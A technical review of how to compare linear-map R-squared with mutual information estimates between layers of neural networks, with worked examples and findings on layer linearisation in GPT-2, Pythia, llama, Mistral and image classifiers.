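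Outliers cause the same problem in continuous data. The paper *Estimating Mutual Information* claimed that the covariances alone set a lower bound on mutual information, but Foster and Grassberger disproved this with a counterexample. In their example, 99% of the pairs lie exactly at the point (1, 1), and the other 1% form a small round cloud around the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The correlation is 0.99, and the formula gives 2.8 bits. But one can learn little more from the source than whether a pair belongs to the cloud, and the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits.

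Foster and Grassberger thought this unlikely in real data except for outliers, but the first tokens of a text are such outliers. In the earlier example, a map that predicted only the difference between first tokens and the rest had an R-squared of 0.89, which the formula converts to about 1.6 bits for a single target number. If one row in 128 is a first token, knowing which rows are first tokens provides only 0.07 bits.

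The correction for the target's shape is its negentropy, the amount by which its entropy falls short of that of a Gaussian with the same variance:

$$J(Y) = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,v) - h(Y),$$

where $h(Y)$ is the target's entropy, computed from its probability density. Negentropy is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else, because a Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. It is about 0.25 bits for a uniform distribution, and it doesn't depend on the target's scale.

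To derive the bound, let $\hat{y}$ be the prediction of any map. Someone who knows the source also knows $\hat{y}$, so subtracting it from the target leaves the remaining uncertainty unchanged. Forgetting the source can only raise that uncertainty, and a Gaussian with the same squared error would have at least as much entropy as the prediction error does. Therefore

$$h(Y\mid X) \;\le\; h(Y-\hat{y}) \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e\,(1-R^2)\,v\big),$$

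and subtracting this from $h(Y)$ gives

$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; -\tfrac12\log_2(1-R^2) - J(Y).$$

*Almost Perfect Privacy for Additive Gaussian Privacy Filters* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2016) uses an equivalent inequality to limit how accurately anyone can reconstruct data from a noisy copy. The bound holds for any fixed map, including a badly fitted one. Overfitting lowers the held-out R-squared, which weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

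If the input is a fair bit, coded as 1 or -1, and the target is that bit plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best prediction is the bit itself, and R-squared is 1/1.01, or 0.990. The Gaussian formula gives 3.33 bits. The target has two narrow peaks, so its negentropy is large, about 2.33 bits. Subtracting it gives a corrected bound of 1.00 bit, which matches the true mutual information. Without the noise, the target's negentropy would be infinite and the bound would be infinity minus infinity. The negentropy is also infinite for any target that repeatedly takes some exact value, such as the output of a ReLU unit that is zero for half of the inputs.

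*ML-PWS* (2025) reports that an estimator that modelled the target's own distribution as Gaussian returned 13 nats at best on heavy-tailed time series with a true mutual information of about 10 nats.

A researcher can estimate the negentropy of one target number from a histogram, since one-dimensional entropy is easy to estimate with tens of thousands of rows. Alternatively, the researcher can avoid the correction by replacing each target value with the value of the same rank in a Gaussian sample, then refitting the linear map. This leaves the mutual information of a continuous target unchanged and makes its negentropy practically zero. Foster and Grassberger prefer to replace both variables with their ranks, which makes them uniform, and they calculated the best possible bound for that case. With a rank correlation of 0.87, the mutual information is guaranteed to be at least about 0.95 bits.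 The Gaussian formula would give 1.04 bits, and the negentropy correction would reduce this to 0.78, which is a valid lower bound but lower than necessary in this case.

Bowsher and Voliotis (2014) prove in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* that no correction is necessary if the source is Gaussian, even when the target isn't. This is useful for simulated data, but the source dimensions have to be jointly Gaussian, which is a strong assumption for a layer of a trained network.

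### Many target dimensions

With many target dimensions, variances give way to determinants of covariance matrices. If $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance matrix of the target and $\Sigma_E$ that of the prediction errors, the mutual information of jointly Gaussian variables is

$$I = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_Y}{\det\Sigma_E} = -\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1-\rho_i^2).$$

*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) derives the determinant form by subtracting entropies, as in the case of one number. The $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The first is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the source numbers and a weighted sum of the target numbers. Each later one is the highest possible correlation between two such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the pairs share no information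 with each other, and the total mutual information is the sum of their bits. Each $\rho_i^2$ is the R-squared for predicting one of these target sums from the source.

Suppose the target has two independent dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the source linearly predicts one of them with an R-squared of 0.99 and the other not at all. If it predicts the dimension with the larger variance, the error variances are 1 and 1 out of a total variance of 101, and pooled R-squared is 0.98. If it predicts the other, the error variances are 100 and 0.01, and pooled R-squared is 0.0098. The canonical correlations are the same in both cases, so the Gaussian information is 3.32 bits in each. Rescaling a dimension changes its weight in pooled R-squared but doesn't change its mutual information with the source.

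A low pooled R-squared beside a high information estimate therefore does not prove that the relation is nonlinear. Converting the pooled score directly would give 2.83 bits when the large dimension is predictable and 0.007 bits when the small one is. Bowsher and Voliotis compare their determinant bound with an older one based on the average squared error, and show that theirs is always at least as tight. In this example, the older bound gives 3.32 bits in the first case and -2.32 bits, which is useless, in the second.

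Converting each dimension's R-squared separately and adding the bits doesn't work either, unless the dimensions are independent. If the target contains nearly the same number twice, the sum counts its information twice. The sum can also be too low. Suppose the source is *a*, and the target contains *a* + *e* and *e*, where *e* is independent noise with the same variance as *a*. The R-squared values are 0.5 and 0, which convert to a total of 0.5 bits. But the difference between the two target numbers is exactly *a*, so the mutual information is infinite.

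*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) computes all the canonical correlations with one singular value decomposition. It adds a small constant to the diagonals of the source and target covariance matrices, factorises each matrix, and uses the factors to standardise the covariance between source and target. The singular values of the result are the canonical correlations. The calculation needs no training and always gives the same answer for the same rows. According to the paper's summary of Czyż and colleagues, this method needed the fewest samples of all the estimators they tested and tolerated mild departures from a Gaussian distribution, but it failed on heavy-tailed and strongly nonlinear data.

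The method overfits more than ordinary regression because it searches for the best directions on both sides. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) found that with 5,000 rows the method could overestimate the information in high-dimensional problems by fitting noise. For two unrelated Gaussian layers of 768 dimensions, where the true value is zero, its expected estimate is about 100 bits with 5,000 rows and 15 bits with 30,000. It is better to reduce the target to a few dozen principal directions, fit the linear map on the training rows, and compute both determinants on the same held-out rows. Dropping target directions cannot raise the mutual information, so the result is still a lower bound on the total.

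For targets that aren't Gaussian, the bound again requires subtracting the negentropy, now of all the target dimensions jointly. This is hard to estimate. Adding up the negentropies of uncorrelated dimensions isn't enough, because the joint negentropy also includes any nonlinear dependence between them. The safest choice is to compute the bound for one target direction at a time, because one-dimensional negentropy is easy to estimate and the information about any single direction is a lower bound on the information about the whole target. The bound from the best direction, chosen on the training rows, may be far below the true information, but it requires no assumption about the joint distribution.

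### The same rows and the same noise

R-squared and an information estimate can be meaningfully compared only if both are computed on the same variables. Most information estimates between layers add noise to the activations or bin them, so the linear map has to predict the noisy or binned target from the noisy or binned source, on the same held-out rows.

Suppose a target copies a Gaussian source with a variance of 1, and the estimator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the target. The mutual information between the source and the noisy target is then 3.33 bits. A linear map fitted to the target without the noise has an R-squared of exactly 1, which converts to infinite mutual information, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the estimator had failed. A map fitted to the noisy target has an R-squared of 0.990, which converts to 3.33 bits.

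Adding noise of a fixed size also makes the information depend somewhat on scale again. If we add the same noise to both dimensions in the example with variances of 100 and 1, the information is 3.31 bits when the high-variance dimension is predictable and 2.83 bits when the low-variance one is. A researcher who wants all dimensions to count equally should add noise proportional to each one's standard deviation, and use that noise for both measurements.

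Binned targets need an extra step because their negentropy is infinite. The step is to number the bins 0, 1, 2 and so on, then add to each target value a uniform random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of everything else. This makes the target continuous without changing the mutual information, since rounding down recovers the bin. For example, if the target is a fair bit that the source predicts perfectly, the new target is uniform between 0 and 2, and R-squared is 0.75. The formula gives 1 bit, and subtracting the negentropy of 0.25 bits leaves a lower bound of 0.75 bits.

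Before comparing a binned estimate with anything else, it is worth checking whether almost every bin holds only one point. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several estimators of the information between a layer and the label on the same held-out points. With every estimate it reports an occupancy ratio, which is high when few regions hold more than one point. Standard corrections for small samples did not help once this ratio exceeded 0.9. One subtracted 5.4 bits on average and produced negative estimates, and others left the estimate within 0.07 bits of the label's entropy, which is the largest possible value.

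### Four possible results

| Information estimate | Linear result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The relation is largely linear | Ask what the estimate adds to the linear bound |
| High | Low | Nonlinear dependence, linear dependence in low-variance directions, or a biased estimate | Check the canonical correlations, then fit a nonlinear predictor on the same split |
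| Below the corrected linear bound by more than sampling error | Any | The estimator has failed | Look for a cap, too little data or poor training |
| Low | Low | Weak dependence, or dependence that both methods miss | Test whether the methods can detect a known dependence |

"High" and "low" here mean large or small compared with the result for shuffled pairs.

### When both are high

Asoodeh and colleagues give an exact expression for what an information estimate can add to R-squared. For one source number and one target number, mutual information equals the Gaussian formula, minus the target's negentropy, plus a term that measures how far the target's distribution at each source value departs from the one a Gaussian model predicts. This last term is zero only if the target is normally distributed around the linear prediction with constant variance. It can be positive because the relation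 is curved, the errors are larger for some source values than for others, or the errors are not normally distributed.

Extra bits don't necessarily mean a much better prediction. Rearranging the bound gives an upper limit on the R-squared of any predictor:

$$R^2 \;\le\; 1 - 2^{-2\,(I + J(Y))} .$$

Suppose the target is Gaussian, a linear map predicts it with an R-squared of 0.99, and the information estimate is 6 bits. The linear result accounts for 3.32 bits, so the estimate adds 2.68. A nonlinear predictor could raise R-squared to at most 0.9998, so the additional information concerns the 1% of the variance that the linear map leaves unexplained. This may matter if small differences affect the network's output, but the relation is still almost entirely linear.

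If the mutual information estimate exceeds the linear bound by less than its own uncertainty, it adds nothing to the linear result, and the researcher can report the linear map alone.

### When only the estimate is high

Low-variance directions are the first explanation to rule out, since testing for them requires only the canonical correlations. If the correlations are low too, the dependence may be nonlinear. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) uses the gap between mutual information and correlation as a measure of nonlinearity. Its example is four relations that all have 1.90 bits of mutual information: a rising line, a falling line, a sine wave and a bell-shaped curve. For jointly Gaussian variables, 1.90 bits would correspond to an R-squared of 0.93.

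An information estimate that is too high could also produce the gap, so the researcher should test for a nonlinear relation directly. One way is to train a small network or another flexible regression on the same training rows and score it on the same held-out rows. The corrected bound also applies to this model's R-squared.

Let the source *X* be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be $Y = X^2$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. As in the earlier example with squared values, a linear map has an R-squared of zero, even though the mutual information is at least 2.4 bits. A predictor that can square its input has an R-squared of 0.995, and its corrected bound accounts for all of the information. A result like this confirms the estimate and identifies the form of the relation.

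Now let the target be *X* times a random sign, plus the same noise, where the sign is independent of *X* and equally likely to be positive or negative. The mutual information is at least 2.3 bits, because the source carries information about the target's magnitude. But for every source value, the target is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average is zero. The prediction that minimises squared error is therefore always zero, and no predictor can achieve an R-squared above zero, however flexible it is or however much data it has.

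Something similar can happen between layers when the source omits something that determines the sign, such as another token position. It also happens when we reverse the first example and predict *X* from $X^2$. A low nonlinear R-squared in one direction is therefore a reason to try the other direction before concluding that the estimator is at fault.

Another remedy is to transform the target. In the example with the random sign, predicting $Y^2$ from $X^2$ gives an R-squared of 0.98, even with a linear map. The theory behind this is that of maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of the source can have with any function of the target. As Asoodeh and colleagues explain, it is always at least as high as the correlation that the best predictor of the untransformed target can achieve. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning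 and Inference*, extend the idea to a whole series of such functions. For variables with finitely many values, they write the joint distribution as

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y)\Big[1+\sum_i \sigma_i\, f_i(x)\, g_i(y)\Big],$$

where each $f_i$ is a function of the source, each $g_i$ a function of the target, and $\sigma_i$ the correlation between them. These correlations are all zero only if the variables are independent. They are a nonlinear version of the canonical correlations, but estimating them can take a great deal of data when some values are rare. For activations, a few simple transformations are a cheaper start, such as the absolute value or square of each target number and the length of the whole target vector.

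If neither a nonlinear predictor nor these transformations reveal any dependence, the information estimate remains unconfirmed. Running the same estimator on shuffled pairs shows whether it returns a high value even when there is no dependence.

### When the estimate falls below the linear bound

Mutual information can't be lower than the corrected linear bound, so an estimate below the bound must be wrong, provided that both measurements used the same variables and the negentropy estimate is accurate. Foster and Grassberger point out that researchers already reject estimators that return clearly negative values, and argue that violating the stronger bound is just as unacceptable. An estimate below the bound is the only one of the four results that settles a question without further experiments.

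Suppose a target has ten independent Gaussian dimensions, and a linear map predicts each with an R-squared of 0.99. The mutual information is at least 33 bits. InfoNCE with a batch of 128 can't return more than 7 bits, so it misses at least 26. Its result is still a valid lower bound, but it is far too low to be a useful estimate, and the linear map gives a much better bound with very little computation. *ML-PWS* shows the same limits on time series. The true value was about 10 nats, but InfoNCE could return at most 5.5 with a batch of 256. SMILE could return at most 10, and MINE diverged.

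Sampling error can also push an estimate slightly below the bound. The relevant confidence interval is for the difference between the two numbers, calculated by repeatedly resampling the documents and repeating both measurements on each sample. Sampling with replacement duplicates rows, which gives a nearest-neighbour estimator neighbours at distance zero and can put copies of one row in both the training and test sets. Random halves of the documents, drawn without replacement, avoid this. For a simple average, the spread between such halves is about the same as the standard error of the full sample. Information estimates often shift with sample size, so the halves should be used only to estimate the spread, and the difference itself should be calculated from the full data.

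Bowsher and Voliotis calculate bootstrap confidence intervals for their regression bounds. They report that a composite estimator based on the bounds gave substantially better inferences than nearest-neighbour estimates alone.

### When both are low

A low R-squared and a low information estimate together are weak evidence of independence, because both methods can miss the same dependence. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* includes several distributions designed to be difficult. One combines Gaussians that share a centre but differ in width, so the source and target tend to be large or small in magnitude together without being correlated. The estimate from canonical correlations was zero, and none of the tested estimators was accurate in a version with five components and 25 dimensions each for the source and target. In another problem, called Waves,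 the best estimate was only half of the true mutual information.

A researcher can measure the procedure's sensitivity by adding one column to the source and one to the target, related to each other in a known way and independent of everything else. If the two columns share 1 bit, the true mutual information rises by exactly 1 bit. If the estimate doesn't rise by about as much, the method couldn't have detected a natural dependence of that size and form either. Making the target column equal to the source column multiplied by a random sign tests the information estimator on a dependence that every regression of the mean misses.

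### Comparing rankings across many layer pairs

Researchers often want to know which pairs of layers in a network are most closely related, such as which of the 66 pairs in a 12-layer network. R-squared and the information estimate may agree on this even if their values differ. Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure of this agreement. It is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and close to zero if the orders are unrelated.

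*When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) makes this comparison for epistasis, the way mutations change one another's effects, in a protein language model, a network trained on protein sequences. The paper fits a separate ridge regression for each of 31 layers and 15 combinations of positions. To set the noise floor, it pairs every input with a target from a different example, whereas an ordinary shuffle can leave a few targets in place. Average R-squared across layers 1 to 30 fell from 0.983 for interactions of order one to 0.962, 0.914 and 0.824 for orders two, three and four. The more stable neural estimates showed the same trend. The paper uses the regressions only to check the trend, since they measure linear decodability and the neural estimates measure nonlinear information in nats.

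The linear results should be converted to bits with the canonical correlations before layer pairs are ranked. With a single target number the conversion doesn't change the order, but with many dimensions it can. Ranking by pooled R-squared would put the two versions of the example with variances of 100 and 1 at opposite ends of the list. Pairs whose estimates are at the estimator's cap should be excluded, because their order is only noise. Pairs can also differ in how much information they could share. This is a particular problem with binned activations, where a layer with low entropy always ranks low.

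Each layer appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the standard formula for the uncertainty of a rank correlation would make the interval too narrow. Drawing random halves of the documents works here too, with both measurements recomputed for all the pairs in each half, and then the rank correlation. With a neural estimator, 20 halves would require 1,320 training runs, so it may be more practical to choose a subset of the pairs in advance. The interval covers the uncertainty due to the choice of text, but it doesn't show whether another network would give the same ranking.

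The rank correlation can also be high just because both measurements fall as layers get further apart, as almost any measure of their relationship does in most networks. Comparing only pairs that are the same number of layers apart removes this effect. For example, a 12-layer network has nine pairs that are three layers apart. The rank correlation among those nine is a harder test, although its confidence interval will be wide.

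Foster and Grassberger plotted the estimated information between one cancer gene and each of 12,599 others, measured under 336 conditions, against the rank correlation of each pair, and drew their lower bound as a curve on the plot. Most points lay above the curve, which formed a rough lower edge. A few fell below it, mostly where the correlation was small, which they attributed to estimator error. Two genes had a rank correlation below 0.1 with the cancer gene but shared more than 0.3 nats with it. Scatter plots of their raw values suggested two populations of cells that behaved differently, which the rank correlation did not show.

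The same plot works for layers, with one point for each pair of layers and the linear bound on the horizontal axis. Points far above the diagonal are candidates for a nonlinear fit, and points below it are evidence against the estimator. With 66 pairs, about three of the 95% intervals would exclude the diagonal by chance even if every true value lay on it, so an isolated exception needs confirmation on new documents.

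## What linear fits have found in trained networks

Linear maps predict some parts of trained networks almost perfectly and others barely at all, and the pattern differs between models of the same size. A high R-squared doesn't guarantee that the network still works when the linear prediction replaces the real activations. Much of the evidence comes from recent preprints, and the most detailed of them covers only small language models.

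### Maps between every pair of layers

In 2023 Yom Din and colleagues fitted a separate linear map, with no constant term, from every layer to every later layer of a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They fitted 1,176 maps for GPT-2 and 300 for BERT, counting the embeddings as a layer. Their heat maps of R-squared show higher scores for the fitted maps than for the identity map throughout both networks. BERT's high scores fall into two groups that roughly match the two halves of the network, so layers seem to predict later layers in their own half better than those in the other half.

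Yom Din and colleagues mainly used the maps to read a network's prediction early. A language model converts its last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. If a map predicts the last layer from an earlier one, the same conversion gives the most probable token at that depth. In the early layers of GPT-2, this token matched the network's final top token 28% to 45% of the time, and it was among the final top ten 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the identity map's rate of matching the final top token was often over 20 percentage points lower. For BERT, the researchers checked the top five candidate words for 50 sentences by hand and judged 85.4% of them plausible with the fitted maps and 52.8% with the identity map.

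The maps can also save computation, because a network can stop early once the confidence of its predicted output is high enough. At 95% agreement with the full network, the fitted maps saved 3.3 of 24 layers in a smaller GPT-2 and 4.8 of 24 in BERT, compared with 1.4 and 3.5 for the identity map.

One of their experiments tested R-squared as a guide for choosing shortcuts through the network. They built shortcuts that alternate between real blocks and linear maps, and picked the combination with the highest product of R-squared scores. This worked well for shortcuts that used up to half of the real blocks. With more real blocks, other combinations predicted the final token better.

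### Feed-forward layers in three small models

Whipp's single-author preprint of June 2026 measures one component in much more detail. It uses a linear map to predict the output of each feed-forward layer from its input in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, all of which have 12 blocks and 768 dimensions. A feed-forward layer works on each token position separately, so the input at a position fully determines the output there. Apart from sampling error, any variance that the linear map misses is therefore due to nonlinearity.

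| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2's blocks alone cover the whole range of scores, from 0.22 to 0.996. The models don't share a trend with depth. GPT-2 is least linear just past the middle, while Pythia becomes steadily more linear after block 6. Both models use the GELU activation function, yet block 1 scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. Whipp concludes that each block's linearity is learned and doesn't follow from the architecture.

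The comparison rules out width, depth and activation function as explanations. But Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs them one after the other, and the two models were trained on different text. Training several copies of one architecture from different random initial weights would test Whipp's conclusion more directly.

The pattern within each model hardly depends on the text. Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and each model's 12 scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with its scores on Wikipedia. R-squared changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, although one block changed by about 0.20.

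Whipp first warns about the gap described earlier, where gradient descent gave 0.25 for block 1 of GPT-2 and the exact solution gave 0.95. A researcher who relied on gradient descent would have mistaken one of GPT-2's most linear blocks for one of its least linear.

Similar scores can also describe very different maps. Whipp calculated an effective rank, the smallest number of directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full map's R-squared. Block 2 of GPT-2 has an effective rank of 1, so nearly all of its pooled score of 0.996 comes from predicting a single direction, and its median output dimension scores only 0.16. Block 0 of Pythia has a slightly lower pooled score of 0.92, but its median dimension scores 0.89 and its effective rank is 376.

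A linear map that predicts many independent directions fairly well can imply far more mutual information than one that predicts a single direction almost perfectly. By the Gaussian formula, one direction with an R-squared of 0.996 shares about 4 bits with the source, while 376 independent directions, each with an R-squared of 0.89, would share about 600 bits.

### What small nonlinear predictors added

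Whipp looked for what the linear maps miss by adding a term that multiplies pairs of weighted sums of the inputs. The median gain in R-squared over the 36 blocks was less than 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. The gain was almost uncorrelated (0.004) with the variance the linear map left unexplained.

A small network with one hidden layer and a quarter of the original layer's parameters did only slightly better than a linear map, raising the score for block 10 of GPT-2 from 0.74 to 0.77. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama, where linear maps scored 0.04 to 0.07, it reached 0.09 and 0.25.

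The feed-forward layer itself is a perfect predictor in all of these cases, so a small network's failure to beat the linear map is only weak evidence against a nonlinear relation.

### Three scores for the same block

The three scores reported earlier for block 10 of GPT-2 were 0.67, 0.74 and a cross-validated mean of 0.43. Whipp attributes the difference between the first two to the sample of tokens. The third is harder to explain. Five folds with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.06 can't include a score above about 0.56, let alone 0.67, so the cross-validation must have differed from the survey in more than which fifth was held out.

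A researcher could call the block mostly linear or mostly nonlinear, depending on which of these numbers they used. The choice also affects a comparison with an information estimate. For a scalar Gaussian target, 0.43 converts to 0.41 bits and 0.74 to 0.97 bits. Block 2 scored 0.996 in every fold to three decimal places, so a single number is adequate for blocks like it. For block 10, it is better to report the range and to compare the block with others only on the same rows.

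### Replacing a layer with its linear map

R-squared measures how well a map predicts activations, but a researcher may care more about how the map affects the network's output. The usual test is to replace the layer with the linear map, run the network on new text and measure its perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token in bits, where the surprise at a token of probability *p* is $-\log_2 p$. A network with a perplexity of 41 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 41 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

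Whipp replaced one feed-forward layer at a time, without any further training:

| Model and block | R-squared | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
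| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The third warning comes from block 0 of llama-160m. Its linear map scores 0.96, but using it raises the model's perplexity from about 41 to about 117, or 1.5 extra bits of surprise per token. A map in block 10 of the same model scores only 0.56 and does much less damage. (In a longer run, the increase for block 1 of GPT-2 was 0.77. Whipp's text attributes this figure to block 2 at one point, but the table of results gives it for block 1.)

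Adding the product term to the map for llama's block 0 raised R-squared by only 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase from 76 to 43. The small part of the variance that the linear map misses evidently has a large effect on later layers. Whipp attributes this to the residual stream's sensitivity to small changes early in the network. Pooled R-squared may also hide larger errors in individual output dimensions, since their median R-squared in this block is only 0.68.

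In TinyLlama, by contrast, the linear maps predicted almost nothing, yet replacing a feed-forward layer with one raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1, from a base of 19.8. Perhaps the model doesn't depend much on any single feed-forward layer, so deleting one would also do little harm. The increase in perplexity from deleting a layer is therefore a useful reference for judging any replacement.

Further training can make a linear replacement for a layer look better than it is. Whipp replaced the feed-forward layer in block 1 of GPT-2 with a linear map and trained only that map for 200 steps on Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity was then 6.92 lower than the unmodified model's. But training the original layer in the same way lowered perplexity by 20.70. The improvement came from adapting to Wikipedia, which the original layer did better than the linear map.

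*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a preprint from March 2026, also measures perplexity after replacing feed-forward layers with linear maps. It fits each map on 10,000 tokens using a singular value decomposition. This method remains stable at condition numbers of 10 million to 100 million, which the preprint gives as typical of transformers. Whipp's figure of about 30 million for GPT-2 falls within this range.

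An experiment by Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, separates variance from usefulness more directly. Salfati projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the directions of greatest variance and discarded the rest:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

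A projection linearly predicts the activations from themselves, and its pooled R-squared is the share of variance it keeps. Here, using predictions with an R-squared of about 0.999 tripled the perplexity.

### Whole blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model

Salfati also fitted linear maps to whole blocks, including attention, in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions. Each map predicted only the update that a block adds to the residual stream, so what the stream carries over doesn't inflate the scores. In Mistral, R-squared rose from 0.17 in block 0 to 0.45 in block 5, 0.58 in block 15, 0.64 in block 25 and 0.93 in block 31. In GPT-2, it was about 0.95 at every depth. Salfati takes the Mistral result as evidence that early blocks build features nonlinearly and late blocks refine them in a nearly linear way.

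That reading needs more support. The fits used 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of dimensions, and the scores appear to come from the same tokens. Ordinary least squares with that many independent tokens would score about 0.5 on pure noise. Block 0 scored only 0.17, which suggests that a ridge penalty constrained the map. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so a fixed penalty would constrain the early maps most and could create part of the trend. The R-squared formula also doesn't subtract the mean, which inflates the score whenever the average update isn't zero.

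The linear map receives only one token position, but the block's attention also draws on earlier positions, so a low score may reflect missing input as well as nonlinearity.

Salfati's replacement test used separate text and is easier to interpret. Replacing Mistral's last block, which has 218 million parameters, with a linear map of 6.3 million parameters raised perplexity by 1.71. Removing only that block's feed-forward layer raised it by 3.05, and replacing the layer with its average output raised it by 4.51. The linear map therefore raised perplexity less than either change to the feed-forward layer alone, although the test covered only 16 text samples.

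When Salfati replaced five blocks with linear maps, one after another, R-squared fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each map passes its errors on through the residual stream, so the next block receives activations unlike those it normally gets. An R-squared measured in the intact network therefore doesn't hold once other blocks have changed.

### Attention layers and the size of the linear part

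Replacing attention layers with linear maps seems to do less harm than one might expect from the layers' design. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues replaced every attention layer after a chosen depth with a linear map that acts on one token position at a time, so no information could move between tokens from that depth on. This still harmed the network's predictions less than replacing the feed-forward layers or the normalisation steps did. The researchers suggest that the network often finishes gathering context in its early layers.

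*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) speeds up large models by replacing attention layers with linear approximations, choosing the layers whose inputs and outputs have the highest canonical correlations. It measures error as the mean squared error divided by the target's total variance, which is 1 minus pooled R-squared, and proves an upper bound on this error in terms of the canonical correlations.

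Canonical correlations are a cautious criterion. If all of them are at least 0.9, the map explains at least 81% of the variance in every direction of the target, so pooled R-squared is at least 0.81. But a high pooled R-squared doesn't guarantee high canonical correlations. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, pooled R-squared was 0.98 although one of the two correlations was zero.

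The canonical correlations $\rho_i$ can also show how many directions a linear map carries from one layer to another. *Activation Transport Operators* summarises them as an effective number of dimensions,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4} .$$

This measure equals 50 if 50 correlations are 1 and the rest are 0. It also equals 50 if those 50 correlations are only 0.1, because it describes only how evenly the correlations are spread. It should therefore be reported alongside R-squared. The paper then tests its maps inside the network by inserting the predicted activations at the later layer. For comparison, it measures the perplexity when that layer receives no information.

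### Recovering a layer's input from its output

Linear maps can also predict a layer's input from its output, which measures how much of the input the layer preserves. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this for nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Each unit in a convolutional layer processes a small patch of the layer's input, and the maps reconstruct these patches from the layer's output. Spiridonov et al. fitted each map on patches from 40,000 images and scored it on patches from 8,000 others.

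Among layers whose patches cover more than one position, the first scored close to 1.0 in seven of the nine networks, while the last scored only 0.1 to 0.4. Depth predicted the score less well than a ratio that Spiridonov and colleagues calculated. The ratio is the number of principal directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical dimensions, but one scored 0.85 and the others scored 0.52, 0.52 and 0.38. The input to the high-scoring layer varied in fewer directions, so its ratio was 3.5, compared with 6.9, 6.8 and 7.6 for the others.

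Training had a small average effect on how well the linear map fit. To measure this effect, each layer's weights were replaced with random ones and the map was refitted on the same inputs. Averaged over layers, R-squared was between 0.10 lower and 0.04 higher with the trained weights than with the random ones, and it was lower in 10 of 13 networks. These small averages partly hide opposite effects. Giving the random weights the singular vectors of the trained ones raised R-squared in 11 networks, while matching how often the trained units were active lowered it in all 13.

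The same control helped explain a difference between two versions of the classifier VGG16, one trained to distinguish 10 classes and the other 100. The average R-squared was 0.124 lower in the 100-class version, and 0.123 lower when the layer under test had random weights. Almost all of the difference therefore came from the activations that reached each layer rather than from how the layer processed them.

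### R-squared and information on the same activations

No published study appears to report both the held-out R-squared of a linear map between two layers of a trained language model and a mutual information estimate for the same activations. The protein study in the previous section comes close, but its regressions predict interactions between mutations, not another layer's activations.

Spiridonov and colleagues made this comparison in a setting small enough to calculate the information exactly. They passed three-by-three black-and-white pixel patches, which have at most 512 possible patterns, through small layers with random or trained weights. They added noise to the outputs because without it the output would normally identify the patch completely, whatever the weights were. With the best possible decoder, R-squared and the exact information had a rank correlation of 0.97. The agreement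 was weaker for restricted decoders, and R-squared gave more weight to high-variance directions than the information did. This supports using R-squared to rank layers when the decoder is good enough, but results from nine-pixel patches may not hold for language models.

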